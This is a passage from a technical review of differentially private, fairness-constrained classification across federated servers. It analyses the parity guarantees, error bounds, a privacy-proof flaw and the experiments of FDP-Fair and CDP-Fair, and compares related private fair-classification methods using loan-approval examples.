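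The correction uses no privacy budget because it works only with numbers that are already noisy. If the noise is too large for the allowed adjustment, the procedure returns nothing. The experiments therefore use a variant that produces a sequence as close as possible to one that never rises.

### The guarantee for parity

Ignoring logarithmic factors, Xue and Yu prove that with high probability

parity gap ≤ α + constant × ρ,

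where

ρ = r^γ + 1/√(SN) + 1/√(SN²ε²).

Here r is the error in the estimated repayment probabilities. The exponent γ describes how many people are near the fair cutoffs. The share of a group within κ of its cutoff is at most a constant times κ^γ. In the loan threshold example, repayment probabilities are spread evenly, so γ = 1.

All three parts of ρ shrink as the servers collect more records. Agarwal's impossibility theorem does not apply, because δ is above zero and the guarantee can fail with a small probability.

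The first part shrinks slowly. With ten servers of 1,000 records each, two features, ε = 1, γ = 1 and repayment probabilities that change at a limited rate as the features change, r is about 0.17, ignoring constants, while the other two parts are 0.01 and 0.0003. If a regulator wants the gap below α itself, the lender can aim for α − ρ, but only if α is larger than ρ. The theorem does not specify its constant, so a lender cannot calculate this margin in percentage points. The proof also excludes populations where the most accurate rule has a gap just below α.

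### The four parts of the extra error

A classifier that slightly exceeds the permitted gap can make fewer mistakes than the best fair classifier, so its extra error can be negative. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) introduced a measure that adds τ times the extra parity gap to the extra error and is never negative. In the loan threshold example with α = 0, the best rule has τ = 0.1. A rule with a gap of one point can have an error 0.098 points lower, so the measure is 0.1 × 1 − 0.098 = 0.002 points.

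With this measure, FDP-Fair's extra error is at most the sum of four terms, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Source of the error | Size of the term |
|---|---|
| Learning repayment probabilities | (SN)^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+d)) |
| Privacy noise in the repayment probabilities | (SN²ε²)^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+2d)) |
| Finding τ from a limited sample | (SN)^(−(1+γ)/(2γ)) |
| Privacy noise in the search for τ | (SN²ε²)^(−(1+γ)/(2γ)) |

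The symbol β measures how smoothly repayment probabilities change with the features. With β = 1 they can change only at a limited rate, and larger values mean smoother changes. More features (a larger d) make the first two terms shrink more slowly, because fewer people resemble any given applicant.

The last two terms disappear when the most accurate rule already has a gap of at most α, because then τ = 0 and the cutoffs do not move. In the loan threshold example, this happens when α is 25 points or more. None of the four terms includes the accuracy lost by requiring parity, such as the 1.25 points in that example, because the comparison is with the best fair classifier.

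The next table gives the four terms for the same ten servers, with β = γ = 1 and d = 2. The numbers show only relative sizes, because the constants are unknown.

| ε | Learning | Its privacy cost | Finding τ | Its privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Finding τ adds little error because τ is a single number, while the repayment probability is a function of all the features. Without privacy, estimating τ adds more error than estimating the repayment probability only when γ exceeds 1 + d/(2β), which is 2 in this example. Then so few people are near the cutoffs that the gap barely changes with τ, which makes the right value hard to find.

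The ordinary error can differ from the best fair classifier's by more than the sum of these four terms. The parity gap may miss its target by as much as ρ, and τ times that miss can add to the difference. With τ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.18, this could add as much as 0.018, more than all four terms together at ε = 1.

The paper's formula for the bandwidth, the distance within which the algorithm treats applicants as similar, contains a misprint. When privacy noise and the search for τ do not matter, the result with the four terms sets the bandwidth to (SN)^(−(1+γ)/(2β+d)), but the theorem behind it implies (SN)^(−1/(2β+d)). In the example, the first formula gives 0.01 and the second gives 0.1. At 0.01, an applicant would have about one similar record among 10,000, too few to estimate a probability.

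### What dividing the data costs

When a server averages N records, the sampling variance is proportional to 1/N and the variance of the privacy noise to 1/(N²ε²). The noise therefore adds as much variance as sampling only N²ε² people would. Averaging over S servers divides the noise variance by S, which raises the equivalent sample to SN²ε² people.

If the total number of records T is fixed, each server has N = T/S, so

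SN²ε² = T²ε²/S.

A single trusted holder would have a private effective sample of T²ε². Splitting the records over S servers divides it by S, which is the square-root-of-sites penalty in another form.

Privacy noise makes the search for τ harder than limited data does only if SN²ε² is smaller than SN, which means

ε < 1/√N.

With 1,000 records per server, the limit is 0.032. Privacy starts to matter at a much larger ε for the repayment probabilities. In the ten-server example, privacy adds more error to these probabilities than limited data does when ε is below (S/N)^(1/4), or 0.32.

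When the central server combines the trees, it weights each server by the smaller of N and N²ε², where N is that server's number of records and ε is its privacy limit. Both can differ between servers. A server with 10,000 records and ε = 0.005 would get a weight of 2,500, which is only 2.5 times the weight of 1,000 given to a server with 1,000 records and ε = 1.

### The single-server version has a privacy flaw

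Xue and Yu also propose a simpler algorithm, CDP-Fair, for data held on one server. It adds one random number to the whole curve of parity gaps, rather than building a tree, and publishes the τ at which the shifted curve first reaches α. Its parity guarantee is tighter, with an excess of about 1/√N + 1/(Nε).

The privacy proof covers only events of the form "τ is at most some value", but differential privacy must hold for every set of outputs. Here it fails for single values, because the curve is a step function that jumps at each person's tipping point, so the published τ is somebody's exact tipping point.

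Suppose the smaller group has 1,000 people in the second half of the data, ε = 1 and δ is one in a million. If one of these people has a tipping point where the curve without noise reaches α, the algorithm publishes that exact value with a probability of nearly 4%. If a different record replaces this person's, the probability drops to zero, unless someone else has the same tipping point. The definition allows a drop to zero only if the probability was at most one in a million.

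FDP-Fair does not have this flaw because every count in its tree has its own noise. It also works with one server.

### Experiments

The simulations use two features and put 30% of people in the smaller group. The most accurate rule has an error of 10.6% and a parity gap of 55.9 percentage points. The label formula as printed would give a gap of about 8 points, but the gap is 55.9 if the formula's factor of 12 also multiplies the group term.

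With that correction, the most accurate rule approves about 93% of the larger group and 37% of the smaller one. Exact parity would approve about 90% of each group and raise the lowest possible error by about 12 percentage points, to about 22%, before any loss of accuracy from limited data or privacy.

Xue and Yu first tested CDP-Fair on 5,000 to 9,000 records with ε between 0.75 and 4, repeating each test 200 times. The average parity gap stayed below the target. The error fell as the sample grew and as privacy loosened. It also fell as the permitted gap α rose, until α was large enough to have no effect. FDP-Fair showed a similar pattern with four to six servers of 2,000 records each.

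They then spread 7,200 records evenly over one to five servers to isolate the effect of dividing the data. With one server, FDP-Fair's error and parity gap were nearly identical to CDP-Fair's. Its error grew with the number of servers, as the theory predicts. Going from one server to five divides the private effective sample by five, which multiplies the privacy term for the repayment probabilities by about 1.7 when β = γ = 1 and there are two features.

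The constants and logarithms that the theory ignores are large at this scale. With five servers of 2,000 records, ε = 1 and δ of one in a million, the tree has 14 layers and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 28 people. An estimate at one value of τ typically adds up seven counts, which raises the noise to 75 people. At each server, the second half of the data includes about 300 people from the smaller group. Averaged over the five servers, the noise in that group's approval rate is about 11 points before the monotonicity correction, compared with a sampling error of about 1.3 points. The two would be equal at an ε of about 10, rather than 1/√2,000, or 0.022. The correction may remove some of this noise, but even if the average gap over 200 runs is below the target, the gap in individual runs can be above it.

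The tests on real data used only one server, so they don't show how the method performs in federated learning. On Adult, the task was to predict income from age, type of employer and education, with groups defined by sex. On 40,000 law school records, the task was to predict admission from test scores, grades and other features, with white and non-white applicants as the groups. On both datasets, the private fair classifiers kept the average gap below the target, while classifiers trained without a parity requirement exceeded it when α was small. Privacy raised the error, but the increase shrank as ε grew.

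On the law school data, the gap of the fair classifier without privacy levelled off as α grew, but the private classifiers' gap kept growing. Xue and Yu think that under strict privacy the classifiers selected almost nobody from one group and too many from the other. Privacy noise can thus create a gap that the parity step must remove.

Several details make the results look better than they would be in practice:

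- The unconstrained classifiers trained on half of the available records, to match the fair ones. A lender with no parity requirement could use all of them, so the comparison may understate the cost of parity.
- In the single-server simulations, each classifier was the average of two that swapped the roles of the two halves. Every record then affected both steps, so the total ε was up to twice the stated value.
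- The simulations used the exact group shares without noise and chose the bandwidth from the data, which also reveals something about the records.

### Algorithms for a single site

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2024), in *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications*, start from any private classifier and then correct it for parity, because noise added after the correction could disturb parity. They measure each group's approval rate with Laplace noise and change randomly chosen decisions, as Duan and colleagues' linear program does, until both rates reach their midpoint. For the lender that approves 60% of group A and 36% of group B, the midpoint is 48%.

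Unlike Xue and Yu's theorem, the guarantee has explicit constants. The expected gap is at most

1/(n_A ε_A) + 1/(n_B ε_B) + √(1/(4n_A)) + √(1/(4n_B)),

where n_A and n_B are the groups' sizes and ε_A and ε_B are the privacy allowances for the two measurements. With 2,000 people in group A, 1,000 in group B and both allowances at 0.05, the limit is 5.7 points. With ten times as many people it is 1.2 points.

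The method changes as few predictions as possible, giving each group equal weight. Like the linear program, though, it does not choose the predictions whose change would reduce accuracy least. The accuracy guarantee is relative to the private classifier that the method starts from, so it does not limit the accuracy lost by training that classifier privately.

On Adult at ε = 3, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh reached an accuracy of 77.6% with a parity gap of 0.7 points. An earlier method, DP-FERMI, which penalizes violations of parity during private training, had a gap of 1.8 points at almost the same accuracy. Both were only slightly more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, which would be right about 75.4% of the time. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's two parity measurements used only 0.1 of the total ε of 3. This fits Xue and Yu's result that privacy adds much less error in the search for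 parity than in learning the labels.

Without privacy, Zeng and colleagues got an accuracy of 79.1% on Adult with a parity gap of 0.8 points. Their accuracy is 1.5 points higher than Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's, but the two studies used different models, so privacy may not explain the whole difference.

*Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) covers decisions with more than two outcomes, such as approving a loan, refusing it or asking for a guarantor. Its method, DP2DP, first makes private estimates of each outcome's probability, then uses noisy gradient descent to find an adjustment to each group's scores, much as FDP-Fair searches for τ.

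The second stage needs no labels, so a lender could use recent applicants whose loans are not yet due. If the two stages use different people, the overall ε is the larger of the two stages' values, not their sum. The second half of each server's data in FDP-Fair could also be unlabeled, because its tipping points do not depend on who repaid.

Say and colleagues prove that, however inaccurate the original probabilities are, the expected parity gap exceeds its target by at most a constant times log n/√n, where n is the number of unlabeled records. They do not bound the extra error, so the theorem does not rule out a fair but useless classifier. On Adult at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, DP2DP made fewer errors than earlier private methods at a similar or smaller parity gap, and its results were close to those of its non-private version.

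### Upper bounds and the shared population

FDP-Fair's four terms are upper bounds on how badly this algorithm can do. They do not prove that every algorithm must lose as much.

Lower bounds are known for parts of the problem. For a single site without privacy, Zeng and colleagues prove a lower bound that includes the error from finding the cutoffs, and give an algorithm that reaches it. For private classification across servers without a parity requirement, *Minimax and Adaptive Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification under Distributed Differential Privacy Constraints* (Auddy, Cai and Chakraborty, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. FDP-Fair matches this rate when the best classifier already satisfies the parity requirement. The fourth term, the error that privacy adds to the search for τ, appears to have no matching lower bound, so a better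 algorithm might reduce it.

FDP-Fair also requires everyone's group, both in training and in decisions, so it raises the same legal problem as any rule with separate cutoffs. Xue and Yu suggest predicting the group from other features or training on noisy group labels. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) compares two populations with the same group sizes. For each population, it takes the best classifier among those that approve as many people as would repay. If the two classifiers are equally accurate, the one for the population with the smaller base-rate gap has the smaller parity gap. This result does not cover several servers or the four costs.

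The assumption of a shared population is harder to relax. FDP-Fair estimates the parity gap as a weighted average of the servers' own gaps, which equals the global gap only if the servers' populations are alike. For the two lenders with different customers, a perfect classifier has no gap at either lender, so the algorithm would leave it unchanged even though the global gap is 24 points. For the two lenders with opposite base rates, the local gaps of +30 and −30 points would cancel out, and the algorithm would again leave the classifier unchanged.

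Auddy and colleagues' method can use data from servers with different repayment probabilities, as long as the servers agree on which people are more likely than not to repay. One of their examples is heart disease data from four hospitals, where a model fitted at one hospital performed very differently at the others.

Their condition does not carry over directly to parity, because a fair classifier uses cutoffs other than one-half. Suppose two banks estimate the repayment probability of the same kind of applicant in group A as 0.55 and 0.65. Both estimates are above one-half, so the most accurate decision at either bank is to approve. If parity requires a cutoff of 0.6 for group A, the first bank's data would support refusing the applicant, while the second bank's data would still support approval.
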